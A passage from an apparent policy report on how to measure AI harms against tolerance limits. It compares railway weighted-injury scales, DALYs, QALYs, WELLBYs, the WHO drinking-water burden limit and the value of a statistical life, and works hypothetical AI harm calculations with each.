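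American road-safety agencies use a finer medical scale with six levels of injury. The US Department of Transportation (2011) assigned each level a fraction of the value of a statistical life, citing a study of the quality-adjusted life years lost to injury. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses, still applies these fractions in its *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026): 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.047 for moderate, 0.105 for serious, 0.266 for severe, 0.593 for critical and 1 for fatal. The agency counts medical bills, lost productivity and property damage separately.

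The American "serious" injury is weighted almost the same as a major injury on the old British scale, but a critical injury counts for nearly six times as much. A scheme with one category for all serious injuries does not reflect that difference, which matters if a new hazard causes, for example, mostly brain damage and few broken arms.

Some weights are conventions. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* (2009) sets a serious rail injury at 0.1 deaths in its definitions, without deriving the number. Counting every death as 1 is also a convention. In a 2006 survey described by Jones-Lee and Spackman, the British public valued preventing the death of an adult trespasser taking a shortcut at 0.41 times the value of preventing a responsible passenger's death. RSSB kept a single value for all deaths, apparently because it doubted that it could defend such a discount in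 court.

### A tolerance limit in weighted injuries

The European Commission's decision counts a serious injury as 0.1 deaths in a tolerance criterion. For each country, the European Railway Agency adds deaths and weighted serious injuries from significant accidents, then divides the sum by a measure of traffic, such as the distance trains travelled. It does this for passengers, employees, level crossing users, trespassers, other people and society as a whole. It uses data from several past years to calculate a national reference value for each category, which the decision defines as the "maximum tolerable level" of that risk.

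This value is an average that gives less weight to unusual years. Each year's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the plain average. If a country's rates over four years were 10, 11, 9 and 30, the plain average would be 15, and the weights would be 1/5, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/15. The reference value would be about 12, so the fourth year raises the limit by less than it would in a plain average.

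A country passes if its figure for the latest year is no higher than the reference value, or if its recent weighted average is no more than 20 percent above it. If the country fails, the agency can remove the worst recent accident from the figures and test again, provided that the accident was worse than any in the years used to set the reference value. Repeated failure leads only to a report to the Commission and, if appropriate, a plan to improve safety.

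Britain still tests its railways against reference values of this kind. Its regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, found acceptable performance in all six categories for 2024 (*Common Safety Indicators*, 2026).

Two features of this limit would be hard to carry over to AI. First, it uses a country's past record as the tolerable level, and a new kind of AI system has no such record. Second, it can exclude the worst accident. This makes sense for regulators who want to know whether everyday safety is getting worse, since one freak crash could hide the trend, but the worst accident matters most to a developer whose main worry is a single catastrophe.

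### When minor injuries outweigh deaths

When a thousand bruises count as one death, minor injuries can add substantially to total harm. In 2010/11, eight passengers died on Britain's mainline railways, but total harm to passengers was 42.6 fatalities and weighted injuries (FWI). The 5,555 minor injuries contributed 10.4 FWI, more than the deaths did. Total harm across passengers, workers and the public was 100.4 FWI, including 40 accidental deaths.

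Anyone who accepts the weights should accept these totals, though some philosophers deny that any number of bruises can add up to a death. A more practical objection is that the totals depend on the weights with the weakest evidence. If RSSB had kept its pre-2008 weight of 1/200 for all minor injuries, the passenger total for 2010/11 would have been 60.0 instead of 42.6 for the same injuries.

The balance between deaths and injuries also affects how much danger each group seems to be in. RSSB's risk model at the time estimated 70.7 accidental deaths a year and 140.9 FWI. Passengers accounted for 15 percent of the expected deaths but 37 percent of the FWI, because they often trip in stations but seldom die there. Members of the public, mostly trespassers, accounted for 79 percent of the deaths and 44 percent of the FWI. Judged by FWI alone, the two groups seem to be at fairly similar risk.

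RSSB dealt with this by publishing both risk profiles and showing deaths separately from weighted injuries in its charts. *Rail safety April 2024 to March 2025* (2025), from the regulator ORR, also gives separate counts of deaths and injuries, although it uses FWI as its index of actual harm. For a tolerance criterion, the equivalent precaution is a second limit on deaths alone. Without one, an operator could offset an extra death by preventing a thousand bruises and still comply.

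Totals can also hide problems with the data. A 2011 review found that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, and its contractors might have failed to report 500 to 600 lost-time injuries over five years. Those injuries amounted to only about 0.5 FWI a year, so omitting them would have barely changed the total, even though the possible underreporting was serious enough to need an independent review.

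The choice of which deaths to include can matter more than any injury weight. RSSB left suicides out of its total of 100.4 FWI. There were 208 that year, five times the number of accidental deaths, and including them would have tripled the total. A regulator of chatbots would face the same choice and find it harder to leave suicides out if the chatbot's replies might have contributed to them.

FWI also counts a death the same whether an accident kills one person or fifty. The British public seems to agree, at least for transport. In a 1994 survey of London Underground users, 67 percent disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. British Rail used a value per death 2.8 times as high for accidents that endanger many people with little control over the risk, but the industry dropped the distinction in 2003. Such surveys are decent evidence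 against scale aversion for train crashes, but weak evidence about an engineered pandemic that could kill millions.

### Which AI harms fit the unit

These weights apply easily to physical injuries from AI, since a broken leg is equally bad whether a misdirected robot or a train causes it. Using them would also fix some oddities in current AI scales. If a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death, the 50 deaths in SB-53 would equal 500 serious injuries, but the law's threshold is only 51. A poisoning that maims 10,000 people would equal at least 1,000 deaths, which would put it at level 4 of the MIT table, two levels above its current place.

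Weighting injuries can also change which system poses the greater physical risk. Of the two invented systems compared earlier, System A causes 2 expected deaths a year and System B causes 0.5. If B also causes 20 serious injuries a year and A causes none, B's total rises to 2.5 FWI, compared with 2 for A.

The railway weights for shock fit AI less well because they cover distress after a particular event, such as a derailment or a verbal assault. Psychological harm from an AI system might build up over months of use, so assessors would need new categories and new surveys to weight them. The choice of weight is also critical when a system has many users. Suppose that 100 million people use a system and one in a thousand has an episode of distress each year. At the railway weight of 1/1,000, the 100,000 episodes equal 100 deaths, about as much as all the accidental harm on Britain's mainline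 railways in 2010/11. At a weight of 1/10,000, they equal 10 deaths. The railways recorded fewer than 300 minor injuries for every accidental death, so an error in the smallest weight had a limited effect on their total, but a similar error could determine the whole result for a widely used AI system.

FWI does not measure financial, political or control harms. It would count deaths and injuries from a blackout but not the outage itself, and injuries in riots after a subverted election but not the subversion itself. If people lost control of an AI system, FWI would record no harm until somebody was hurt.

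The table of weights would be hard to extend to other kinds of harm, because the standard gamble works for harms that one person suffers and that a treatment could cure. A researcher could ask what risk of death someone would accept to avoid losing their savings, but the answer would depend heavily on their wealth. The question doesn't work for a subverted election, because each voter bears only a small part of the harm. Many voters might refuse any personal risk to prevent it, just as most respondents refused any risk to cure a moderate injury, and their refusals would put the election's weight at zero.

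## Can lost years of healthy life serve as the common measure?

Health agencies measure harm mainly in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Railway weights, by contrast, are the same whether distress from shock lasts a day or a year, and whether a passenger who dies was 30 or 80. According to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, which reports the Global Burden of Disease study's results for 2023, the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs that year. Early deaths accounted for 1.81 billion and illness and injury for 990 million, so counting only deaths misses about a third of the loss.

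### DALYs and QALYs

The DALYs lost to a condition are the sum of two parts. NHMRC's *A3.4 Defining the health outcome target*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, gives the standard formulas:

- Years of life lost = number of deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death
- Years lived with disability = number of new cases × disability weight × average duration in years

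The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as being dead. "Disability" here means any loss of health, including a few days of diarrhoea.

The Global Burden of Disease study takes remaining life expectancy from a single reference table, built from the longest life expectancy observed in any population of more than 5 million, as *The burden of brain disorders in Norway* explains. A death at 30 therefore counts as the same number of lost years in Norway as in Chad, although 30-year-olds in Chad have a lower life expectancy. When someone has two conditions at once, the study multiplies the fractions of health that each condition leaves instead of adding the disability weights. Weights of 0.4 and 0.2 combine to 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, and no combination can exceed 1.

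The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is an older measure than the DALY. One QALY is a year in full health or the equivalent in poorer health, such as two years at a quality of 0.5. Health economists use QALYs to measure the health gained from a treatment, whereas DALYs measure the health lost to a disease, which makes DALYs better suited to a risk limit. QALY calculations also usually start from the life expectancy of the actual patients instead of an ideal table, and they allow negative values for states that people consider worse than death. A quality of 0.7 corresponds roughly to a disability weight of 0.3, but the two numbers come from different surveys and need not add up to exactly 1.

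### How surveys produce the weights

In 1996, a panel of ten health experts rated 483 states of health to produce the first large set of weights. Critics objected to giving so few people that much influence, and the recent weights reflect the answers of more than 60,000 members of the public, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*.

The 2010 round set the current method. *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year* describes surveys of 14,710 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, plus 16,328 people online. Respondents read short lay descriptions of two people's health states, drawn at random from a set of 220, and said which person was healthier.

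Each answer ranks two health states, and a statistical model uses the level of disagreement among respondents to estimate how far apart the states are in severity. If respondents split evenly, the model gives the two states the same severity. If 84 percent consider the first healthier, it places them one standard deviation apart, and if 98 percent do, about two. The model assumes that people disagree more when two states are closer in severity. This is plausible for a mild and a moderate cough, but less plausible for deafness and depression, where people may disagree because they care about different things.

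The distances still have to be placed on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), so some respondents also compared two health programmes, one that saves lives and one that prevents illness. Someone who thinks that preventing 1,000 rapid deaths does as much good as preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong condition gives that condition a weight of 1,000/5,000, or 0.2.

QALY weights more often come from questions about the respondent's own life. In a time trade-off, a respondent who can't decide between ten years with a condition and seven in full health gives the condition a weight of 0.7. In the standard gamble, which the British road survey used for injuries, the respondent accepts a risk of death, rather than a shorter life, in exchange for full health. Cautious people accept only small risks, so this method tends to make illness look milder.

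The global weights that NHMRC uses are 0.074 for mild diarrhoea, 0.188 for moderate diarrhoea and 0.247 for severe diarrhoea. For depression, they are 0.145 for a mild episode, 0.396 for a moderate one and 0.658 for a severe one. A year of moderate depression therefore counts as nearly five months of lost life.

National surveys match the global weights more closely in how they rank conditions than in the size of the weights. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries* repeated the exercise with 37,318 people and found weights from 0.004 for mild anaemia to 0.707 for an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck. These correlated highly with the global weights, but 55 of the 226 health states that could be compared differed by more than a factor of two. An assessor who only needs to rank illnesses can probably rely on the weights, but one who tests a total against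 a limit should check whether doubling or halving them changes the result.

### How the order changes

Suppose a reference table gives 59 more years of life at age 30 and 13 more at age 80. Three harms then compare as follows.

| Harm | Deaths | Calculation | DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death at 30 | 1 | 1 × 59 | 59 |
| One death at 80 | 1 | 1 × 13 | 13 |
| 1,000 six-month episodes of moderate depression | 0 | 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.396 | 198 |

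A count of deaths ranks the two deaths equally and gives the depression no weight. In DALYs, the depression is more than three times as bad as the death at 30, which is more than four times as bad as the death at 80. The depression would still rank worst if every episode were mild, at 72.5 DALYs. It ranks below the death at 30 only if its disability weight is under 0.118.

To use the formula, an assessor must also state how long a harm lasts, which the railway weights for shock leave out. In the earlier example, 100,000 episodes of distress among a chatbot's users equalled 100 deaths at the railway weight of 1/1,000. If each episode is two weeks of mild depression, the total is about 560 DALYs, or nine deaths at age 30. If each is six months of moderate depression, the total is 19,800 DALYs, or 336 deaths at that age.

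### The drinking-water limit

The clearest example of a tolerance criterion in DALYs is for drinking water. The World Health Organization's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality*, which advises national regulators, sets the tolerable burden of disease at one millionth of a DALY per person per year. That is about half a minute of healthy life per person each year, or one healthy year across a city of a million. By comparison, all disease in the Netherlands causes a loss of 273,000 DALYs per million people per year, according to *Human health impact of chemical contaminants in drinking water* (2011), from the Dutch water research institute KWR.

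WHO wanted a common metric because contaminated water can cause anything from a mild stomach upset to cancer. Water companies sometimes have to increase one risk to reduce another. Ozone, for example, kills microbes but also produces bromate, which may cause kidney cancer.

WHO derived the figure of one millionth from a cancer limit. Sinclair, O'Toole and colleagues (2015) reconstructed the calculation in *Evolution of regulatory targets for drinking water quality*. WHO already tolerated one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people over a 70-year lifetime. At 11.4 DALYs per case of kidney cancer, this gives 0.00001 × 11.4 / 70, or 1.6 millionths of a DALY per person per year, which WHO rounded down to one millionth. Sinclair and colleagues could not find the 11.4 in the publication that WHO cited for it, which gives a median of 10. This discrepancy hardly matters after rounding, but the choice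 of cancer limit matters more. A background report from 2003 mentioned a limit of one cancer death per million people, which would have made the DALY limit about 0.2 millionths.

WHO applies the limit to microbes by working backwards from DALYs to the treatment the water needs. Its example uses polluted river water and one microbe from each of three groups: Cryptosporidium (a parasite), Campylobacter (a bacterium) and rotavirus.

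| | Cryptosporidium | Campylobacter | Rotavirus, rich countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALYs per case of illness | 0.0015 | 0.0046 | 0.014 |
| Share of people susceptible | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Tolerable illness per year, whole population | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Tolerable concentration in tap water | 1 per 79,000 litres | 1 per 9,500 litres | 1 per 90,000 litres |
| Concentration in the river | 10 per litre | 100 per litre | 10 per litre |
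| Reduction needed | about 780,000-fold | about 950,000-fold | about 910,000-fold |

For Cryptosporidium, dividing one millionth by 0.0015 gives a tolerable rate of one illness per 1,500 people per year. About 70 percent of infections cause illness, so the tolerable infection rate is roughly one per 1,050 people per year, or 2.6 per million people per day. One organism has a 20 percent chance of infecting whoever swallows it. If people drink a litre of unboiled tap water a day, the water can contain at most one organism per 79,000 litres. Nobody can routinely test for so low a concentration, so regulators require a level of treatment instead.

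The same DALY limit allows three times as many illnesses from Cryptosporidium as from Campylobacter, because each Cryptosporidium illness is milder. Uncomfortably, the limit also requires more thorough water treatment in poor countries. A thousand cases of rotavirus cause 14 DALYs where children can reach a hospital and 480 where many cannot. Poor countries also have a larger share of people young enough to catch it. To meet the limit, a poor country must therefore remove rotavirus from the same river water about 100 times more thoroughly than a rich one.

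Limits for chemicals have a looser connection to DALYs. For chemicals that damage DNA and can cause cancer at any dose, WHO uses the original limit of one extra case per 100,000 people over a lifetime, however severe the cancer. If one cancer causes 20 DALYs per case and another causes 2, their guideline values permit about 2.9 and 0.29 millionths of a DALY per person per year. For most other chemicals, toxicologists find the highest dose that does no detectable harm, usually in animals, and divide it by a safety factor, typically 100. WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* (2022) acknowledges that the resulting values may not directly reflect the DALY target. So even in the best example of a common metric, a large share of the limits are set by other methods, mainly because nobody knows how many people a low dose makes ill.

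WHO also applies the limit to each hazard separately, reasoning that a single hazard usually dominates at any one time. Ten hazards, each at the limit, would together cause ten times the tolerable burden. WHO advises excluding floods and other emergencies from the average concentrations used to set routine treatment, and planning for them separately. This avoids overtreating water all year, but it would suit frontier AI as badly as the railway rule that can exclude the worst accident.

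The limit would be strict if it included emergencies. One millionth of a DALY a year for each of 8 billion people is 8,000 DALYs a year. An engineered pandemic that killed 80 million people, with an average loss of 40 years each, would cause 3.2 billion DALYs. To meet the limit, the yearly probability of such a pandemic would have to stay below one in 400,000, even if the AI system did no other harm.

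### Is one millionth too strict?

Water regulators have been slow to adopt limits based on disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). When *Using disability-adjusted life years to set health-based targets* appeared, Australia's guidelines for recycled water were the only national ones to use them. Regulators in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand preferred a limit of one infection per 10,000 people per year, however mild the illness. For Cryptosporidium and Campylobacter, that is seven to ten times stricter than the DALY limit in WHO's example. Australia has since extended the DALY limit to microbes in ordinary drinking water, though NHMRC's *1.3.2 Health-based targets* keeps separate methods for chemicals.

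WHO accepts that a limit ten or a hundred times as high may be more realistic where people also catch the same diseases from food and poor sanitation. Mara, Hamilton and colleagues, in *Options for Updating the 2006 WHO Guidelines*, proposed the hundredfold increase for crops irrigated with wastewater. They calculated that people in developing countries already lost 0.0119 DALYs each per year to diarrhoea. Their proposed limit of 0.0001 would add less than 1 percent to this loss, too little to detect, and would allow much cheaper wastewater treatment.

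Their argument is good where the money saved would prevent more disease elsewhere. As a general rule, though, comparing a new risk with existing disease allows more of that risk to fall on people who are already sick. The comparison also fails when there are many sources of risk, because a hundred activities that each added 0.0001 would nearly double the burden. Sinclair and colleagues raise a similar doubt about rich countries, where the benefit of meeting the limit is too small to measure and exists only in models.

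WHO kept the limit at one millionth in its June 2026 revision. Water Online (2026) reported that WHO has begun work on a fifth edition, with evidence reviews of contaminants such as PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals.

### Whose years count for less?

In the table above, a death at age 80 counts for 22 percent of a death at age 30. If a regulator set the severity threshold S at 2,000 DALYs, 50 deaths at age 30 would exceed it, at 2,950 DALYs, but exceeding it at age 80 would take 154 deaths. An AI system that mainly endangered nursing home residents could therefore pass when one that endangered the same number of schoolchildren would fail.

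Defenders reply that the measure values a year equally no matter who lives it, and that someone who dies at 30 loses far more than someone who dies at 80. This is a reasonable basis for choosing which disease to treat first, but a weaker one for limiting how much danger a company may impose, because people of 80 have not agreed to accept more danger. A regulator can meet most of the objection by also setting a limit, the same for all ages, on each person's chance of being killed.

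The objection that these measures devalue disabled people applies most strongly to QALYs. If a treatment gives ten more years to someone whose quality of life scores 0.7, it counts as 7 QALYs, against 10 for someone in full health. DALYs avoid this when assessors add up deaths, because the reference table is not adjusted for disability, and a disabled person's death at 30 counts as the full 59 years lost. The problem returns when assessors calculate the benefit of preventing that death. With a disability weight of 0.3, the survivor would still lose 0.3 DALYs a year, so the net benefit is only about 41 DALYs. A risk limit can avoid this by counting every death at its full value, without subtracting the ill health the victim would have had.

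People also disagree about who should judge how bad a condition is. Most survey respondents do not have the condition they are judging, and people who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. Respondents to the Global Burden of Disease surveys judge only who is healthier, so the resulting weights are meant to describe health, not the worth of a life. That distinction is fair, but it disappears once someone adds the weights to years lost through death.

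American law reflects these objections. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. The ban also covers similar measures that discount a life because of disability. When Medicare negotiates drug prices, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bars it from using research that gives less value to extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people. Neither provision applies to limits on AI risk, but an American regulator who proposed a limit measured in QALYs should expect the same objections.

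Early DALY estimates were also open to criticism for giving extra weight to years lived as a young adult and for discounting future years by 3 percent annually. The Global Burden of Disease study dropped both practices in 2010. Discounting alone would cut the death at 30 from 59 DALYs to about 28 and the death at 80 from 13 to about 11, which narrows the gap between young and old. Discounting matters more for slow or delayed harms, because a death a century from now would count for only 5 percent of a death today. Economists discount money partly because it can earn a return in the meantime, but a year of life can't be invested. Undiscounted DALYs are easier to defend for a tolerance limit.

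### Harms outside health and the WELLBY

None of these repairs helps DALYs measure harms other than illness. If a fraud empties someone's savings account, DALYs count any depression that follows but not the lost money. Like the railway measure, they count a blackout or a subverted election only by the harm it does to people's health.

The wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is an attempt to measure more than health. One WELLBY is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The British Treasury included it in its 2021 guidance on appraising public spending. Since people can report their satisfaction after any event, a WELLBY can in principle cover unemployment, fear of crime or the loss of a home as well as illness. If a fraud lowered the life satisfaction of 10,000 victims by half a point each for a year, the loss would be 5,000 WELLBYs.

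To compare the fraud with deaths, an assessor has to decide which satisfaction score is equivalent to being dead, and there is no agreed answer. If the score is 0, a 30-year-old with a satisfaction of 7 and 59 years to live loses 413 WELLBYs by dying, and the fraud equals about 12 such deaths. If it is 2, the loss is 295 WELLBYs and the fraud equals about 17 deaths. The unit also relies on the assumption that a step from 2 to 3 means as much as a step from 7 to 8, the same assumption that makes averages of severity levels unreliable.

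Of the two invented systems compared at the start, System A was worse only if a subverted election was at least as bad as 15,000 deaths. Suppose that the subversion lowers the satisfaction of 50 million adults for one year. A drop of 0.05 points would be a loss of 2.5 million WELLBYs, equal to about 6,000 deaths at age 30, so System B would be worse. A drop of 0.15 points would equal about 18,000 deaths, so System A would be worse. The ranking would therefore depend on a difference of a tenth of a point in a survey, in a year when much else would also affect people's mood. Citizens who adapted to the new regime, or who feared to criticise it, might report no drop at all. And if people lost control of an AI system without noticing, their satisfaction would not change until they felt the consequences.

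WELLBYs are therefore most useful for harms that people feel and researchers can trace to a cause, such as fraud, harassment or job loss.

### Psychological harm from chatbots

Psychological harm from AI is the most obvious place to use DALYs, since depressive and anxiety disorders are among the three largest causes of years lived with disability worldwide. Yet as of December 2026 there seems to be no published estimate of AI harms in DALYs, QALYs or WELLBYs. Researchers are still collecting cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from users and people close to them, who were asked about the platform, withdrawal from other relationships and the kind of harm. Volunteered reports can show what goes wrong, but not how often it happens among all users.

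*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) proposes a more systematic count. The question in its case study is how many conversations per year involve a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when a user in the United States seeks support. This count measures exposure, like a count of microbes in tap water. Water experts can go on to calculate DALYs because they have estimates of how often a given dose makes people ill. Researchers lack a similar estimate of how often such a chatbot conversation leads to an illness or death that would not otherwise have happened.

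Suppose that a chatbot with 100 million users has a million of these conversations a year. If one in 1,000 causes six months of moderate depression, the result is 198 DALYs. If one in 100,000 leads to a suicide at age 30, the ten deaths add another 590. The total of 788 is 7.9 millionths of a DALY per user a year, about eight times the drinking-water limit. If the chatbot caused only a tenth of those cases, the total would be just under the limit.

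Deaths make up three quarters of that total, and an assessor could easily leave them out. The Global Burden of Disease study attributes no deaths to most mental disorders and records suicides under self-harm, so its published burden of depression excludes suicides. Using only the depression figures would lower the estimate for this chatbot from eight millionths of a DALY per user to two millionths.

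## How are deaths and damage converted into money?

Most economic damage already has a price, so it can be measured directly in money, though not in years of healthy life. Adding deaths to a single dollar total first requires working out what preventing a death is worth, because deaths have no market price.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists start from what people would pay for small improvements in safety. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $130 to remove it. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) in this group is $13 million. British officials call this the "value of a prevented fatality". HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising policies, stresses that it is the value of a small change in risk,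 not of a life.

One way to find the $130 is to look at wages. If a job carries an extra 4 in 100,000 risk of death per year and pays $520 a year more than a safer job, workers who take it accept $520 / 0.00004, or $13 million per expected death. This is only right if the jobs are otherwise identical, but dangerous jobs are often unpleasant in other ways. If $200 of the extra pay is for night shifts, the true figure is $8 million. Other errors make the estimate too low. Some workers don't know how dangerous their job is or can't find a safer one, and the people who mind danger least are most likely to take dangerous jobs.

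The main alternative is a stated preference survey, in which people say what they would pay to reduce a risk. Researchers can include people outside the workforce and ask about the exact risk in question. But respondents don't actually have to pay, which tends to inflate their answers, and many people struggle with small probabilities. Someone who would pay $130 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death may offer the same for a 5 in 100,000 risk. The first answer implies that preventing one death is worth $13 million, and the second implies $2.6 million. PolicyBristol (2018), the University of Bristol's policy unit, pointed out that two survey methods behind the British figures gave widely different values for preventing the same injury.

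HM Treasury recommends surveys only when good evidence from people's behaviour is lacking, because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. Yet Britain's value for preventing a death comes from surveys. *Michael Jones-Lee and the value of statistical life, health and safety* credits Jones-Lee, an economist, with proposing the method in the late 1960s and running the first large survey for the transport department in the early 1980s.

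The official American figure, which is based on wage studies, is much higher. The US Department of Transportation updates its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for prices and incomes, and since March 2026 has set the figure at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. For 2020 it was $11.6 million. The British Treasury's figure that year was £2 million, according to *Estimating the monetary value of the deaths prevented* (2020), a study of the first Covid lockdown. At 2020 exchange rates the American value was more than four times the British one. Americans are richer, but by much less than that, so most of the gap probably comes from the different methods.

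The British government also values healthy life in money, at £70,000 per QALY in 2020–21 prices, according to a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Livermore, *Cost Benefit Analysis*, 2025). If a death at 30 costs 59 healthy years and a death at 80 costs 13, as in the earlier comparison, the deaths are valued at £4.1 million and £0.9 million. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) notes that NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service should fund, generally uses only £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. At £30,000, the death at 30 is valued at £1.8 million. Readers therefore can't check a total if the assessor says only that it uses "the official British value".

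The American figure has risen by 56 percent since 2012, when it was $9.1 million. At the current figure, the $1 billion threshold in California's SB-53 is equivalent to 70 deaths, while the law's other threshold is 50 people. If the figure keeps growing at the same pace, it will reach $20 million in about 2035 and the two thresholds will match.

### What counts as economic damage?

Economic damage consists mainly of lost assets, lost output and the cost of responding. Money that passes from a victim to a criminal is harder to classify, because the criminal gains what the victim loses. Suppose criminals use an AI system to attack a manufacturer with ransomware, causing the following hypothetical losses.

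| | Company's loss | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrecked machines | $20 million | $20 million |
| Lost output, after savings on materials | $50 million | $20 million |
| Restoring the computer systems | $15 million | $15 million |
| Ransom | $10 million | $0 or $10 million |
| **Total** | **$95 million** | **$55 million or $65 million** |

Society loses less output than the company does because competitors make $30 million of the missing goods. If the attack had stopped the only supplier of a component, with no competitors to replace its output, society could have lost more than the supplier because the supplier's customers' factories would have stopped too.

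An economist who treats the ransom as an ordinary transfer leaves it out, since the money still exists. HM Treasury warns that this understates the importance of preventing fraud. For fraud against the government, it prefers a "one-sided" transfer, counting the victim's loss and ignoring the criminal's gain. That rule is also better for a tolerance limit, because otherwise a system that helped thieves take $10 billion would be counted as doing no harm beyond the cost of police, courts and security.

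Excluding transfers could greatly reduce estimates of cyber harm. Fraud and malware made up most of Anterola and colleagues' $67.9 billion total, and much of what victims lose to these crimes goes to the criminals. Victims' losses also leave out some real costs, because firms and households that haven't been attacked still pay for protection.

Double counting is the most common way of overstating losses. A machine's value already reflects the output it will produce, so an assessor who adds the lost output over its remaining life to its full value counts the same loss twice. In the table, lost output therefore covers only the weeks before replacements arrive.

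The same problem arises when assessors add lost earnings to the value of a statistical life. People who pay to stay alive are paying partly for what their future earnings would buy. Suppose that an attack kills a 40-year-old who would have earned $60,000 a year for another 25 years. Adding the $1.5 million of lost earnings to the $14.2 million value of a statistical life would count most of those earnings twice. If the victim would have spent $45,000 a year on themselves, only the other $15,000 a year, or $375,000 in all, is a separate loss to other people. Medical bills and emergency services are also separate losses. The error is easy to miss because a forecast of how far a pandemic would reduce national output already includes the loss of the work that the dead would have done.

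### From small risks to catastrophes

The value of a statistical life holds for small changes in risk. Someone who would pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would, at the same rate, pay $1.3 million to avoid a 1 in 10 risk, but most people don't have $1.3 million. Applying the same rate to large risks therefore overstates what people would pay to avoid them. It also understates the compensation people would require to accept them, since many would not accept certain death for any sum. Wolff, a philosopher, asks whether there is any reason to expect the value to stay constant across types and sizes of risk, even for one person.

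The value can still be used for some catastrophes. Suppose an AI system creates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a pandemic that would kill 1 percent of a country's 300 million people. Each person's risk of death rises by 1 in 100,000 a year, the same risk as in the $130 example. At $130 each, they would pay a total of $39 billion a year to remove it. A limit on expected harm per year can use that figure, though it covers only what people would pay for their own safety, not what they would pay to keep their families and society intact.

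A severity threshold is different because it describes the event after it has happened. Three million deaths at $13 million each come to $39 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. No survey or wage study supports that total, because nobody was asked to pay such a sum or could pay it. It would be safer to state the severity of such an event in deaths. The value of human survival as a whole is a separate question.

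Real cases can easily fall outside the range of risks where these values apply, as the British lockdown of 2020 did. *Estimating the monetary value of the deaths prevented* put the expected number of Covid deaths prevented by the policy at around 159,000. At £2 million each, preventing them would be worth £318 billion. But those deaths amount to an average risk of about 1 in 420 across the British population, more than 200 times the risk in the $130 example. The £2 million figure also assumed a victim of average age, and Covid mostly killed older people.

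### Rich and poor countries

People with more money can pay more for safety, so the value of a statistical life rises with income. An AI system can harm people in many countries at once, so an assessor has to choose between using each country's value and using one value for everyone.

Suppose an AI-enabled attack kills 100 people in a rich country and 100 in a poor one where incomes, at comparable prices, are a twentieth as high. If the rich country uses the American value of $14.2 million per death and the value falls in proportion to income, the poor country's value is $710,000 per death. For using the same value in both countries, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) offer interim figures in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* until the World Health Organization updates its methods. They project that the global average will rise by 159.8 percent to 9.77 million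 international dollars by 2100, which implies a starting value of about 3.8 million.

| | 100 deaths in the rich country | 100 deaths in the poor country | Deaths needed to exceed $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rates | $1,420 million | $71 million | 71 in the rich country, 1,409 in the poor one |
| One equal rate | $380 million | $380 million | 264 in either |

A tolerance limit should value a death at the same rate in every country. National rates make sense when a government spends its own people's money on their safety. If a poor country spent $14 million to prevent each death on its roads, it would have to give up vaccines and clinics that save far more lives for the same sum. That reasoning doesn't apply when a company in a rich country endangers people in a poor one. Those people don't receive the savings when the company leaves out a safeguard, and national rates would let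 the company reduce its measured harm by releasing a risky system only in poor countries.

Financial losses have a related problem, because losing $1,000 hurts a poor household more than a rich one. To adjust for this within Britain, HM Treasury divides the country's median income by that of the affected group and raises the result to the power of 1.3. Between the two countries above, with the rich one as the baseline, the weight would be 20^1.3, or about 49, so a theft of $1,000 in the poor country would count as much as a theft of $49,000 in the rich one.

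Applying the same weight to deaths multiplies the poor country's $71 million by 49, giving about $3.5 billion, so its 100 deaths would count for more than twice as much as the rich country's. If the value of a statistical life also varied with income to the power of 1.3, the two adjustments would cancel and every death would count the same. It is simpler to use one rate for all deaths and apply income weights only to money. HM Treasury requires analysts to show the unweighted figures as well, which would be wise here because a weight of 49 can dominate a total.

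### Harm in the future

A yearly limit needs no discounting if the harm occurs within the same year. But some harm comes much later, for example if someone steals a model today and uses it in an attack decades from now. HM Treasury discounts most costs and benefits at 3.5 percent a year for 30 years, then at 3 percent up to year 75 and 2.5 percent after that. It discounts effects on life and health at only 1.5 percent, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people grow richer.

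These two rates change how deaths compare with dollars. Today, 70 deaths at $14.2 million each are about as bad as a $1 billion loss. If both happen 50 years from now, the deaths have a present value of about $475 million and the financial loss about $197 million. A death in year 50 therefore counts the same as about $34 million of damage in that year. This is defensible if people will by then be rich enough to pay that much for safety, but few readers of a dollar total would notice this assumption.

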